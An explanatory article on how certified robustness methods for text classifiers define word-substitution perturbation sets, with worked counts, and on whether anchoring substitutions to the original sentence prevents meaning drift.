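# How certified text-robustness methods build perturbation sets from word substitutions, and whether anchoring them to the original sentence limits meaning drift

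## What a robustness certificate for a text classifier guarantees

A robustness certificate for a text classifier is a proof that the classifier gives the same answer for every altered sentence in a stated set. The first certificates for neural networks that process text date from 2019. Researchers developed them because automated attacks could change a classifier's answer by swapping a few words for similar ones. The altered sentences usually come from lists of the replacements an attacker may use for each word. A certificate therefore applies to one classifier, one original sentence and one choice of lists.

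### Classifiers, word vectors and attacks

A text classifier takes a text and returns one label from a fixed list. A spam filter returns "spam" or "not spam", and a sentiment classifier returns "positive" or "negative". *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022) traces attempts to fool such systems to spammers who began evading filters almost twenty years earlier.

A neural classifier first replaces each word with a word vector, a list of numbers (often 300) learned from large amounts of text. Words that occur in similar contexts get vectors that are close together. Later layers combine the vectors into one score per label, and the classifier predicts the label with the highest score.

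An attacker can also use word vectors to find replacements for a word by looking up its nearest neighbors. Plain vectors are a poor guide for this because words that occur in similar contexts, such as "good" and "bad", get similar vectors. Attackers therefore often use counter-fitted vectors, which are adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. The classifier under attack uses its own, separate vectors.

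Much of the work on certificates starts from an attack in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* by Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018). At each step, the attack picks a word, finds up to eight neighbors within a fixed distance, discards those that a language model rates as unlikely in context, and inserts the remaining word that most raises the wrong label's score. A genetic algorithm repeats this step across a population of 60 altered texts for at most 20 rounds, recombining the more successful ones. The attacker needs only the classifier's scores. On film reviews, the attack changed the prediction in 97% of cases while replacing 14.7% of the words on average. The classifier labeled one review that complained of "terrible acting, terrible plot" as positive after the attack replaced "terrible" with "horrific" and changed a few other words.

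Changing one word can change a text classifier's prediction. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) describes a review containing the words "I've finally found a movie worse than", which a normally trained classifier correctly labeled negative. When "discovered" replaced "found", the same classifier labeled the review positive, although no human reader would change their mind about it.

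Four test collections recur in this literature:

- IMDB: film reviews, positive or negative, about 229 words long on average.
- SST (Stanford Sentiment Treebank): single sentences from film reviews, with the same two labels.
- AG News: short news items, which the classifier sorts by topic.
- SNLI (Stanford Natural Language Inference): pairs of sentences, where the classifier decides whether the first (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. Attackers may usually change only the hypothesis, which averages nine words.

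### Upper and lower bounds on robustness

The perturbation set of a sentence contains the original and the altered versions under consideration. Researchers want to know a classifier's robust accuracy, the share of test sentences that it labels correctly in every version. Measuring this directly requires running the classifier on all the versions. With the word lists that Jia and colleagues used, IMDB reviews have a median of 10<sup>31</sup> versions and a maximum of 10<sup>271</sup>.

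An attack tries only a small part of the perturbation set. If it finds a version that the classifier gets wrong, the classifier is not robust on that sentence, but if it finds none, a better attack might still succeed. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, which can be much lower.

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, measured how far accuracy under attack overstates true robust accuracy, using perturbation sets small enough to check exhaustively. With up to three synonym swaps per SST sentence, no sentence had more than 5,136 versions. A normally trained classifier scored 71.3% under attack and 69.8% under the exhaustive check, so the attack missed little. It did miss some plain cases, such as a positive sentence about something Hollywood "too rarely provides", which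 the classifier labelled negative when "gives" replaced "provides". With up to three typing errors instead of synonym swaps, some sentences had as many as 1.4 million versions. A classifier trained to resist the attack scored 74.9% under it, but its true robust accuracy was 25.8%.

A certificate gives a lower bound on the same quantity. Many certification methods compute limits on the classifier's scores over a region that contains the whole perturbation set but is somewhat larger and easier to handle. If the correct label wins even in the worst case within those limits, it wins for every sentence in the set. If it does not, the result is inconclusive, because the worst case may lie in the extra region, which contains no actual sentences. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) call such a failure a false alarm, and their method in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction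 Refinement* is designed to reduce the number of false alarms.

Certified accuracy is the share of test sentences that the classifier labels correctly and for which the method also finds a certificate. Some robust sentences will fail to get one, so the three quantities always stand in this order:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

Jia and colleagues' results on 1,000 IMDB reviews show how much the gap between the two ends can vary. All three rows are for convolutional networks.

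| Training method | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under the genetic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| With randomly altered reviews added | 0.3% | 35.2% |
| With the certificate's worst case as part of the training goal | 74.2% | 75.0% |

In the last row, the true robust accuracy lies within a window of 0.8 percentage points. In the middle row, it could be anywhere from almost zero to 35%, which a reader couldn't tell from either number alone. Training the classifier to be certifiable lowered its accuracy on unaltered reviews to 81%, compared with 89% after standard training. Computing all the certificates took five seconds, while the attack on the same reviews ran for over three hours.

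Certified accuracy has to include correctness because a robustness certificate does not guarantee it. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives the usual condition. For a classifier *f* and a sentence *x* with perturbation set *B*(*x*), robustness requires *f*(*x̃*) = *f*(*x*) for every *x̃* in *B*(*x*). This condition does not involve the true label, so a classifier that returned "positive" for every text would satisfy it for every sentence. Some methods strictly prove the condition. Others, based on randomized smoothing, establish it with a chosen high level of statistical confidence, and for a classifier that takes a majority vote over randomly altered copies of the text.

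Two recent papers report "certified robust accuracy" that is accuracy under one particular attack, so their figures are only upper bounds on robust accuracy. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) reports 84.3% on IMDB, and *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) reports 90.7% on a collection of questions from Yahoo! Answers. The 2026 figure also counts only sentences that the classifier got right before the attack. Since it got 63.3% of the unaltered test set right, it still classified about 57% of all test sentences correctly under the attack.

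### The mathematical claim and the linguistic claim

Calling a classifier "robust to synonym substitution" makes two claims. The mathematical claim is that the prediction stays constant over the perturbation set. The linguistic claim is that every sentence in the set still deserves the original label, or still means what the original meant. A certificate proves only the mathematical claim. The linguistic claim is an assumption built into the lists of replacement words, and no later step of the calculation checks it. A word's synonym set is its list of replacements plus the word itself, and "synonym" here means any word in that set, even if a dictionary wouldn't list it as one.

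Jia and colleagues say they chose their word substitution lists so that an altered text is "likely" to be grammatical and to keep its label. They relied on a study with human readers by Alzantot and colleagues to support this.

In an example from Asthana and colleagues where the assumption fails, an attack changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic", and the classifier's answer moved from negative to positive. The statistics count this attack as a success, although the classifier was right both times. If a perturbation set contained both sentences and a certificate covered it, the classifier would give both the same label, so the proof would be valid but would guarantee an error on one of them. Enlarging a perturbation set makes the certificate stronger, but it also raises the chance that the certificate requires a wrong answer somewhere.

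The risk is greatest when the definition of the perturbation set includes no list of allowed substitutes. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines a certificate for classifiers built on large language models by the number of changed words. The prediction must stay the same for every sentence that differs from the original in at most *d* words. In the paper's motivating example, the attacker makes a mild change, replacing "thoughtful" with "polite" in a sentence about an airline's response to delayed flights. Taken literally, however, the definition with *d* = 1 allows any word in the vocabulary in that position, including "appalling".

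Sets defined by distance between vectors have the same weakness. In *NLP Verification* (2024), Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues consider a classifier that should recognize when a user asks whether they are talking to a human. A region of vector space around "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" might also contain the vector of "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is a different question. Verifying the region would then guarantee that the classifier mislabels the second question. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch between regions of vector space and the meanings of sentences the embedding gap. It matters for current work because Liu and colleagues and *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) both use small balls around word vectors to stand for synonyms.

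### Keeping the label and keeping the meaning

The linguistic claim can mean that an altered sentence keeps its true label or, more strongly, that it keeps its meaning. Calling the airline's response "polite" instead of "thoughtful" is still a compliment, so the sentiment label stays the same, but "polite" is much weaker praise.

Alzantot and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to judge both the sentiment of altered reviews and their similarity to the originals. Across 100 altered reviews, 92.3% of the volunteers' answers matched the original sentiment. The average similarity rating was 2.23 on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), slightly on the similar side of the midpoint. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, considered the similarity question too lenient, because two texts that differ in a few words can look similar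 whatever those words are. They ran the same attack on IMDB again and asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 2.70, below the neutral point. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different examples, but it suggests that a text can lose a fair amount of its meaning while readers still recognize its sentiment.

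A perturbation can also change a text's true label. Asthana and colleagues collected successful attacks by twelve methods, some of which alter characters instead of whole words, and had people label a sample of the results. The original label still applied to 51% of the sentiment texts and 81% of the abuse detection texts. These percentages do not represent perturbation sets in general, because attacks search for texts that change the classifier's answer and easily find ones whose true label has changed. If such texts are in the perturbation set, a certificate has to cover them too.

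A substitution can also preserve meaning but change the correct label. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates Modern from Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct answer. Whether a substitution preserves the label therefore depends on the task as well as the words. Replacing "comedy" with "drama" may not change the sentiment of a film review, but in SNLI it could make an entailed hypothesis false. Certified accuracy on a given task requires only that substitutions preserve the label. Promising users that rewording a text won't affect the outcome requires the stronger condition that substitutions preserve meaning.

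### The problem of accumulating changes

A certificate covers many replacements together, so even with a careful list, replacements that are each acceptable alone may add up to an unacceptable change in meaning. This buildup over several substitutions is called meaning drift. The genetic attack is likely to cause it because it looks up neighbors in the already altered text and can replace the same word more than once. Jia and colleagues named semantic drift as a consequence of such repeated replacement. Their own perturbation sets are anchored to the original sentence, which means that the original sentence determines all the allowed replacements and each position may change at most once.

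The question is whether anchoring prevents small changes of meaning from adding up, or prevents only one of the ways this happens. This matters for current certificates as much as for those of 2019, because Bouri and Saoud (2025) and Bouri et al. (2026) still define the perturbation set in essentially the same way, by allowing each word to be kept or freely replaced with one of its near neighbors.

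## The product of synonym sets and the count budget

A perturbation set for word substitution is defined by a list of allowed replacements for each word and a rule for combining replacements in one sentence. The lists determine how a single replacement can change the meaning, while the rule determines how many replacements can occur together and therefore how much their effects can add up. Most certified methods use the simplest rule, which lets each position take any word from its own list regardless of the choices at other positions.

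### Building the lists

Jia and colleagues used the genetic attack's rule for finding candidates, which takes up to eight of a word's nearest counter-fitted neighbors within a fixed distance. Alzantot and colleagues had set that distance at 0.5, and Bouri and Saoud still used eight neighbors and 0.5 in 2025. A word can therefore have zero to eight alternatives. In Jia and colleagues' vocabulary of 50,000 words, 24,389 have no neighbor close enough.

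Words without a counter-fitted vector have no alternatives either, so a classifier could reach a high certified accuracy by basing its predictions on these words, which the attacker cannot change. To prevent this, Jia and colleagues deleted all such words from the IMDB reviews.

A neighbor can be a fair synonym in general and still make no sense in a particular sentence. Jia and colleagues therefore filter the candidates with a language model, a program that assigns a probability to a stretch of text. For each candidate *x̃*<sub>i</sub> at position *i*, they take the six words on either side and keep the candidate only if

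log P(*x*<sub>i−6</sub> … *x̃*<sub>i</sub> … *x*<sub>i+6</sub>) ≥ log P(*x*<sub>i−6</sub> … *x*<sub>i</sub> … *x*<sub>i+6</sub>) − 5

With natural logarithms, a candidate passes unless it reduces the probability of the 13-word window by a factor of more than about 148. This threshold is lenient but absolute. Alzantot and colleagues instead ranked the candidates and kept the best four, so a word with four poor candidates would keep all of them. Their slower language model also limited them to one word of context on each side.

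Jia and colleagues apply the filter only when they test a classifier. They train it to handle every neighbor, including those the filter would remove, because they want it to be robust over a larger set instead of adapting to the quirks of one language model.

Other researchers start from a lexicon. Huang and colleagues use pairs from PPDB, a large database of paraphrases, and keep a pair only if both words have the same fine-grained part of speech. *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020) uses the same database and the same kind of filter but allows only the closest synonym, so each word has at most one alternative.

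A third approach sets a similarity threshold but does not limit the length of the list. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) allows every word whose vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the original word's vector. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For vectors of length one, 0.8 corresponds to a distance of about 0.63, which is looser than Alzantot and colleagues' 0.5. The comparison is rough because Ye and colleagues applied a second correction to their counter-fitted vectors.

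However researchers build the synonym lists, the certificate covers only the words on them. Bouri and Saoud object that most certified defenses assume access to the attacker's synonym set, and Bouri and colleagues repeat the objection in 2026. The assumption matters because attacks draw their replacements from different sources. Of the attacks Bouri and Saoud use for testing, two find replacements with counter-fitted vectors, one uses the dictionary database WordNet, and one uses HowNet, which breaks words down into basic units of meaning. A certificate for lists built from counter-fitted vectors gives no guarantee against a word that only WordNet supplies. Both papers nevertheless state their own guarantee over a fixed list of near neighbors.

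### How counter-fitting changes the neighbors

Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, start from existing word vectors and two lists of word pairs. The 31,828 synonym pairs come from PPDB, and the 12,802 antonym pairs come from PPDB and WordNet. The method then adjusts the vectors to make the sum of three penalties as small as possible. Writing *d* for the distance between two vectors (one minus their cosine similarity), the penalties are:

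- Antonyms: each antonym pair adds max(0, 1 − *d*). The penalty pushes the two words apart and disappears once their vectors are at right angles.
- Synonyms: each synonym pair adds *d* itself, which pulls the two words together until their vectors point the same way.
- Preservation: each pair of words that started within 0.2 of each other adds max(0, *d*<sub>new</sub> − *d*<sub>old</sub>), the amount by which the pair has moved apart.

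The three penalties have equal weight, and the whole calculation takes less than two minutes on a laptop.

In GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, the five nearest neighbors of "expensive" are "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive". After counter-fitting, they are "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford", so the antonyms "cheaper" and "inexpensive" are no longer among them. Counter-fitting also raised the vectors' rank correlation with human similarity judgments from 0.41 to 0.58 on a standard test.

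"Afford" is not a synonym of "expensive", but it appears because of how the method works. The antonym penalty applies only to pairs that the lexicons list as antonyms. No penalty separates words that are merely related, such as "expensive" and "afford" or "British" and "BBC", and if they started out close, the preservation penalty keeps them close. Mrkšić and colleagues also examined eight pairs whose similarity another set of vectors had badly overrated. Counter-fitting corrected four of them, including "north" and "south", but not "groom" and "bride" or "dinner" and "breakfast". A list built from these vectors could therefore offer "breakfast" as a replacement for "dinner", and the distance threshold and a part-of-speech check might not exclude it.

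### Why some lists are one-way

The distance between two words is the same in both directions, but one word can be on another's list of nearest neighbors without the reverse being true. Suppose three words lie on a line, with A at 0, B at 1 and C at 1.5, and each word's list holds only its single nearest neighbor. A's list then contains B, while B's list contains C and not A. If each list instead holds every word within a distance of 1, A and B are on each other's lists, and so are B and C.

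Researchers outside robustness know well that one word can be among another's nearest neighbors without the reverse being true. *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017), which matches words across languages by their vectors, calls nearest neighbors "by nature asymmetric". In high-dimensional spaces, some vectors are hubs, which are near neighbors of many others, and some are anti-hubs, which are near neighbors of none. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) attributes the asymmetry to position, because under a symmetric distance, points near the center of the data appear closer to all the other points. A hub among the counter-fitted vectors would appear on many words' lists, although its own list could hold only eight of those words.

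When each word's list contains up to eight nearest neighbors within a distance threshold, the asymmetry arises only where the limit of eight takes effect. If neither of two words has more than eight neighbors within the threshold, each is on the other's list or neither is. If a word has more than eight, its list leaves out the more distant ones, though the word may still be on their lists.

The language-model filter adds a second source of asymmetry. If replacing a common word with a rare one lowers the log-probability by 8, the filter rejects the swap. But if the original sentence contains the rare word, the filter accepts the reverse swap because it raises the log-probability by 8.

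Ye and colleagues assume that synonymy is symmetric, so a word belongs to the synonym set of each of its synonyms. Their similarity threshold guarantees this. Symmetry does not affect the certificate for a single sentence, because the calculation uses only the synonym lists of that sentence's own words. But if the lists are one-way, the original sentence may be missing from the perturbation set of an altered sentence.

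### Defining and counting the sets

Let *x* = *x*<sub>1</sub> … *x*<sub>L</sub> be a sentence of *L* words, and let *S*(*x*, *i*) be the synonym set for position *i*, including *x*<sub>i</sub> itself. The product set contains every sentence that takes one word from each synonym set:

*B*(*x*) = { *x̃* : *x̃*<sub>i</sub> ∈ *S*(*x*, *i*) for every *i* }

A count budget *R* adds a second condition, that *x̃* differs from *x* in at most *R* positions:

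*B*<sub>R</sub>(*x*) = { *x̃* ∈ *B*(*x*) : the number of positions with *x̃*<sub>i</sub> ≠ *x*<sub>i</sub> is at most *R* }

Setting *R* = 0 leaves only the original sentence, and setting *R* = *L* gives back the whole product set. Huang and colleagues train with a budget of three and test with budgets from one to six. Ye and colleagues define the set with a general *R* but mainly study *R* = *L*, which they describe as the most challenging case. Jia and colleagues, and both papers by Bouri and his coauthors, use no budget at all. (Huang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues write the budget as δ, a letter that Jia and colleagues use for the language-model threshold.)

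The size of these sets depends on the number of alternatives at each position. Write *m*<sub>i</sub> for that number, so that *m*<sub>i</sub> is one less than the size of *S*(*x*, *i*). If exactly two positions change, say the first and the fourth, there are *m*<sub>1</sub> × *m*<sub>4</sub> ways to do it. Adding up such products over every choice of *k* positions gives the number of sentences with exactly *k* changes. Mathematicians call this sum the *k*-th elementary symmetric polynomial, *e*<sub>k</sub>(*m*<sub>1</sub>, …, *m*<sub>L</sub>), with *e*<sub>0</sub> = 1 for the unchanged sentence. The budgeted set therefore has

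|*B*<sub>R</sub>(*x*)| = *e*<sub>0</sub> + *e*<sub>1</sub> + … + *e*<sub>R</sub>

sentences. Without a cap, the sum simplifies to (1 + *m*<sub>1</sub>)(1 + *m*<sub>2</sub>) … (1 + *m*<sub>L</sub>), because each position either keeps its word or takes one of its *m*<sub>i</sub> alternatives.

Take the sentence "Critics enjoyed this film", and suppose that the lists are as follows:

- "critics": "reviewers", "commentators", "pundits"
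- "enjoyed": "loved", "liked"
- "this": no alternatives
- "film": "movie", "picture", "feature", "flick"

The numbers of alternatives are 3, 2, 0 and 4.

| Words changed | Sentences with exactly this many changes | Sentences with at most this many |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 + 2 + 0 + 4 = 9 | 10 |
| 2 | (3 × 2) + (3 × 4) + (2 × 4) = 26 | 36 |
| 3 | 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 | 60 |
| 4 | 0 | 60 |

The last line matches the product formula because 4 × 3 × 1 × 5 = 60. Since "this" has no alternatives, at most three words can change, so a budget of three doesn't restrict the substitutions in this sentence.

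Huang and colleagues' counts for typing errors can be used to check the formula because they allow exactly one wrong key per letter. Their example "you 've seen them a million times ." has 26 letters, so up to three errors give 26 + 325 + 2,600 = 2,951 altered versions, the number they report. With a budget of one, the largest typing-error set for an SST sentence has 206 members, which are the original sentence and 205 single errors. For that sentence, the formula gives 21,116 members with a budget of two and 1,436,026 with a budget of three, and both match the published figures.

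With synonym swaps, the largest sets on SST have 49, 674 and 5,136 members for budgets of one, two and three. If the 49 includes the original, as the typing-error counts do, one sentence has 48 alternatives. If each alternative replaced a different word, a budget of two would give 1,177 sentences. No sentence has more than 674 at that budget, so some words in this one must have several alternatives each. The set is smaller because two alternatives for the same word can't appear together.

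Huang and colleagues found an exhaustive check practical up to a budget of five for synonym swaps on SST, but only up to three for typing errors.

The uncapped sets for IMDB are far larger, with a median of 10<sup>31</sup> versions per review and a maximum of 10<sup>271</sup>, as Jia and colleagues report. Since no word has more than eight alternatives, a review needs at least 33 replaceable words to reach 10<sup>31</sup> versions. In a review of average length, about 229 words, that could leave most words with no alternatives. The missing cap accounts for most of the gap between IMDB and SST, though reviews are also longer than SST sentences. A review with exactly 33 replaceable words and eight alternatives for each has about 3 × 10<sup>31</sup> versions without a cap and 2,827,529 with a budget of three substitutions.

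### What free combination assumes

In a product set, whether a replacement is allowed never depends on the other replacements. Treating the whole set as harmless therefore assumes that replacements that are acceptable alone are also acceptable together. Formally, it assumes that if every sentence in *B*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) keeps the meaning of *x*, then every sentence in *B*<sub>R</sub>(*x*) does too.

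With a budget of one, the assumption isn't needed, because a careful person could check every sentence in the set by checking the lists. As the budget grows, more sentences depend on the assumption. For "Critics enjoyed this film", someone who approved all nine single replacements would have judged ten of the 60 sentences, counting the original. The other 50, including "Pundits liked this flick", would depend on the assumption.

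Replacements that are each acceptable alone can change a sentence's meaning when combined. Consider the sentence "The sequel is good, but the original is excellent." Replacing either "good" or "excellent" with "great" still leaves the original as the better film. Replacing both gives "The sequel is great, but the original is great", which loses the comparison, even though each word was replaced only once and both replacements came from the original sentence's lists. The comparison depends on the difference between the two words, and a separate list for each word can't ensure that this difference is kept.

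Zhang and colleagues' experiments include a similar case. Two swaps turn "a dream cast of solid female talent" into "a dreaming casting of solid female talent", and the classifier's prediction changes from positive to negative. "A dream casting" would still be praise, but "a dreaming cast" is already odd, and the phrase with both swaps means very little.

The language-model filter doesn't fill this gap, because Jia and colleagues score each candidate word with the rest of the text unchanged. Two neighboring replacements can each pass with a drop of 4 in log-probability, while the sentence with both might drop by 8, or by much more if the new words clash. The method never computes this combined drop. The genetic attack has an advantage over the anchored definition here, because Alzantot and colleagues score each new word inside the already altered text, so their check accounts for earlier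 replacements of neighboring words. But in that setup, changing one word can allow or forbid changes to others, which Jia and colleagues describe as a "hard-to-define attack surface". They avoid this by scoring against the original text, which keeps the set of allowed substitutions fixed but leaves combinations unchecked.

The human evidence behind the lists also covers fewer combinations than the certificates do. Alzantot and colleagues cut their reviews to 100 words and let the attack change at most 20% of them, so the volunteers never saw a review with more than 20 changes. For SNLI the cap was 25%, or two words in a nine-word hypothesis. They expected a higher cap to make the attack more successful but lower the average quality of the altered texts. Jia and colleagues' product set has no cap, so it includes texts in which every replaceable word is different. Alzantot and colleagues' study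 offers some support for moderate numbers of changes, but none for changes that extensive.

Other papers adopt the assumption without testing it. Ye and colleagues expect human readers to find the same meaning in every sentence of the budgeted set. Bouri and Saoud introduce the product set as a way to "ensure semantic consistency", but its definition does not restrict which replacements occur together.

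Researchers accept the assumption because it lets them describe an enormous set with short lists of alternatives. Nine alternatives generate the 60 versions of the example sentence, and 264 generate the 3 × 10<sup>31</sup> versions of the hypothetical review. Checking whether a sentence belongs to the set takes one lookup per position.

Free combination can also simplify the search for the worst case. If a classifier gives each word a score and adds the scores up, the lowest total over the product set can be found by taking the lowest-scoring option at each position separately, without forming any combinations. A count budget makes this only slightly harder, because the largest possible drop in the total is the sum of the *R* largest drops at individual positions. Neural networks don't simply add up word scores, so certificates for them need more elaborate methods, but those methods rely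 on the same separation into positions.

Positions can be treated separately only if their synonym lists don't depend on each other. A rule such as "replace 'good' only if 'excellent' stays" links two positions. A calculation that treats them separately would have to ignore the rule and cover a larger set, including sentences the rule forbids. With many such rules, even finding the worst case for the additive classifier could become a hard search problem.

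### What a count ignores

A count budget limits how many replacements can combine, and so how much the method relies on the independence assumption. But it treats all replacements as equal. In one of the altered reviews that Jia and colleagues print, the attack changed "favorite" to "favourite" and also changed "I ca n't wait till this comes out" to "I could n't wait unless this comes out". The first change only switches to British spelling, while replacing "till" with "unless" turns an expression of impatience into something close to nonsense. A budget of one would allow either replacement, because each counts as one change.

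The count also doesn't restrict which words change. Replacing "film" with "movie" in a review doesn't change its verdict, but replacing the one adjective that carries the verdict might. In the same set of examples, the attack changed "some of the worst writing" to "some of the toughest writing", which no longer clearly condemns the writing. A budget of three allows three changes of this kind, just as it allows three changes to neutral nouns.

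A fixed limit on substitutions also lets a larger share of a short text change than of a long one. Three changes are a third of a nine-word SNLI hypothesis but little more than 1% of an average IMDB review. Alzantot and colleagues' percentage caps adjust for length, but they too allow all the changes to fall within one clause. A reader might not notice 20 replacements scattered through a long review, but 20 in its concluding sentences could change its conclusion.

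### Stating that each piece of text changes once

By definition, the product set allows at most one replacement per position, because it picks exactly one word for each position from a list that depends only on the original sentence. This limit is harder to state when an attacker may also delete words, repeat them or make typing errors, since positions then shift and one change might act on the result of another. Zhang and colleagues handle this with a small formal language for describing perturbation sets.

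A specification in their language is a list of pairs, {(*T*<sub>1</sub>, δ<sub>1</sub>), …, (*T*<sub>n</sub>, δ<sub>n</sub>)}. Each *T* is a type of change, and δ is the largest number of times it may occur. Each type of change consists of a pattern φ that matches replaceable pieces of text and a function *f* that gives the allowed replacements for each piece. For example, φ might match the word "nice", and *f* might return "enjoyable" and "pleasant".

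An altered text *y* belongs to the set for *x* if someone could produce it as follows:

1. Find pieces of the original text *x* that match the patterns.
2. Make sure that no two of the chosen pieces overlap.
3. Make sure that each type of change occurs no more often than its δ allows.
4. Replace each chosen piece with one of the options that *f* gives for it, and leave everything else as it was.

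The first two conditions together ensure that each piece of text changes at most once. All the matches come from *x*, so no replacement can act on the result of another. The matches don't overlap, so no character of the original is replaced twice.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the rule with "This house is nice". One type of change replaces "nice" with "enjoyable" or "pleasant", another swaps two adjacent vowels, and each may occur at most once. The resulting set has six members, which combine "house" or "huose" with "nice", "enjoyable" or "pleasant". Although "pleasant" contains the adjacent vowels "ea", "plaesant" is not in the set because "pleasant" was not in the original text. Likewise, if "pleasant" had its own synonym list that included "agreeable", "nice" could not become "agreeable" by way of "pleasant", even with a budget of two synonym changes.

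The budgeted product set is a special case of this language in which φ matches any word that has alternatives, *f* returns those alternatives, and δ = *R*. Jia and colleagues' language-model filter is harder to express this way, because *f* depends only on the matched piece and not on the words around it.

For sentences from SST, Zhang and colleagues combine up to two synonym swaps with up to two deletions of very common words ("and", "the", "a", "to", "of"), up to two repeated words, or both. The sets grow quickly but can still be checked exhaustively. With up to four deletions and two synonym swaps, a text of 56 words and punctuation marks has at most 68,002 versions. Character edits soon produce too many versions to check exhaustively. Up to four deletions and one typing error in a text of 300 characters give about 20 billion.

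Separate budgets can also limit changes to some words more strictly than others, which a single count can't do. For instance, substitutions of words that express a judgment could have a budget of one, and substitutions of all other words a budget of five. Zhang and colleagues instead use separate budgets for different kinds of edits, and count every synonym swap the same regardless of the word.

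## Anchored sets and chained substitutions

An attacker who replaces several words can look up replacements for the words in the original sentence or in the already altered text. If the lookup always uses the original sentence, every replacement comes from a list which that sentence determines. Using the altered text allows a replacement to be replaced in turn, so the same word can change repeatedly.

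### Two ways to apply the same lists

In an anchored set, the original sentence *x* determines the synonym set *S*(*x*, *i*) for every position before any word changes. The product set and its budgeted version are both anchored, so whether a sentence belongs to them doesn't depend on the sequence of substitutions an attacker used to produce it.

A chained substitution is a sequence of texts *x*<sup>(0)</sup>, *x*<sup>(1)</sup>, *x*<sup>(2)</sup>, …, where *x*<sup>(0)</sup> is the original. At each step the attacker picks a position *i* in the current text *x*<sup>(t)</sup> and replaces the word there with a member of *S*(*x*<sup>(t)</sup>, *i*). Each replacement changes the neighbors at that position and the language-model scores at nearby positions. The two definitions agree after one step, because the first replacement always starts from the original, but they can differ from the second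 step on.

Let *N*(*w*) be the neighbors of a word *w*, ignoring the language model. The words within *k* hops of *w* are then

*H*<sub>0</sub>(*w*) = {*w*}, and *H*<sub>k+1</sub>(*w*) = *H*<sub>k</sub>(*w*) plus the neighbors of every word in *H*<sub>k</sub>(*w*).

With one-hop lists, an anchored set keeps each position inside *H*<sub>1</sub>. A chain that changes the same position *k* times can reach any word in *H*<sub>k</sub> that passes the language model's filter. Since the vocabulary is finite, *H*<sub>k</sub> eventually stops growing, and the limit contains every word that a chain can reach from *w*. This limit is the connected component of *w* if the lists are symmetric, but the component can be larger if some lists are one-way, because connectedness does not depend on the direction of the hops.

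A distance limit on each hop doesn't limit how far the whole chain can move. For vectors of length one, the genetic attack's limit of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of about 29 degrees, so four hops could turn a word's vector through a right angle, the target angle between antonyms in counter-fitting. Morris and colleagues give the attack's limit as a cosine similarity of 0.75, or about 41 degrees, in which case three hops could be enough. Both hop counts assume that suitable words lie along the way.

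### The genetic attack step by step

The attack by Alzantot and colleagues is the standard example of chained substitution. Its basic operation, Perturb, takes the current text and makes one replacement:

1. Pick a position at random, skipping common articles and prepositions. A word's chance of selection is proportional to its number of neighbors within the distance limit.
2. Look up the neighbors of the word now in that position.
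3. Keep the four that best fit the surrounding words of the current text.
4. Insert the candidate that gives the wrong label its highest score.

The attack first applies Perturb to the original text 60 separate times, producing 60 texts with one change each. Each round starts by checking whether the highest-scoring text gets the wrong label. If it doesn't, the attack keeps that text unchanged and builds 59 new ones. To build each new text, it draws two parents, favoring those with higher scores, takes each word at random from either parent, and applies Perturb to the result. The attack stops after 20 rounds if it hasn't succeeded.

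In this published procedure, Perturb can pick a position that has already changed, in which case step 2 looks up the neighbors of the replacement. Each round adds at most one hop at any position, so a text tested in round 20 could contain a word 20 hops from the original word. Recombining two parents can't lengthen a chain, because each word comes from a single parent.

Recombination creates word combinations that the language model has never scored, for example when one parent changed an adjective and the other changed the noun beside it. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, point out that the original code doesn't check such texts against the attack's constraints. Their version checks each child, retries up to 20 times, and uses one of the parents if every attempt fails.

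The attack's cap on changed words doesn't limit the number of hops either, if it counts the words that differ from the original. Once an SNLI hypothesis has reached its cap of two changed words, an attacker can still replace those two words again without raising the count. A text could therefore stay within a strict cap even if one of its words had moved far from the original word.

### Why Jia and colleagues anchored their sets

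In addition to two main reasons for anchoring, Jia and colleagues gave the practical reason that a chained attack has to recompute its language-model scores in every round.

Their first main reason was that one change can allow or forbid another, which makes the chained set hard to define. Suppose the sentence is "The fast food was cheap", and the language model rejects "quick food" but accepts "fast meal" and "quick meal". The attacker can't replace "fast" with "quick" at first, but can after replacing "food" with "meal". After both changes, the attacker can no longer turn "meal" back into "food", because that would produce "quick food".

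Deciding whether "The quick meal was cheap" belongs to the chained set requires finding a valid order of substitutions. Ten changed positions have 3,628,800 possible orders, even if no word changes twice. A certificate has to cover every sentence in a set, so its designers need a way to describe the set without tracing every possible attack.

When substitutions are anchored to the original sentence, their order doesn't matter. If an altered sentence differs from the original at three positions, whether each replacement is allowed depends only on the original, so making one doesn't affect whether the others are allowed. All six orders are valid and produce the same sentence, and every intermediate sentence also belongs to the set.

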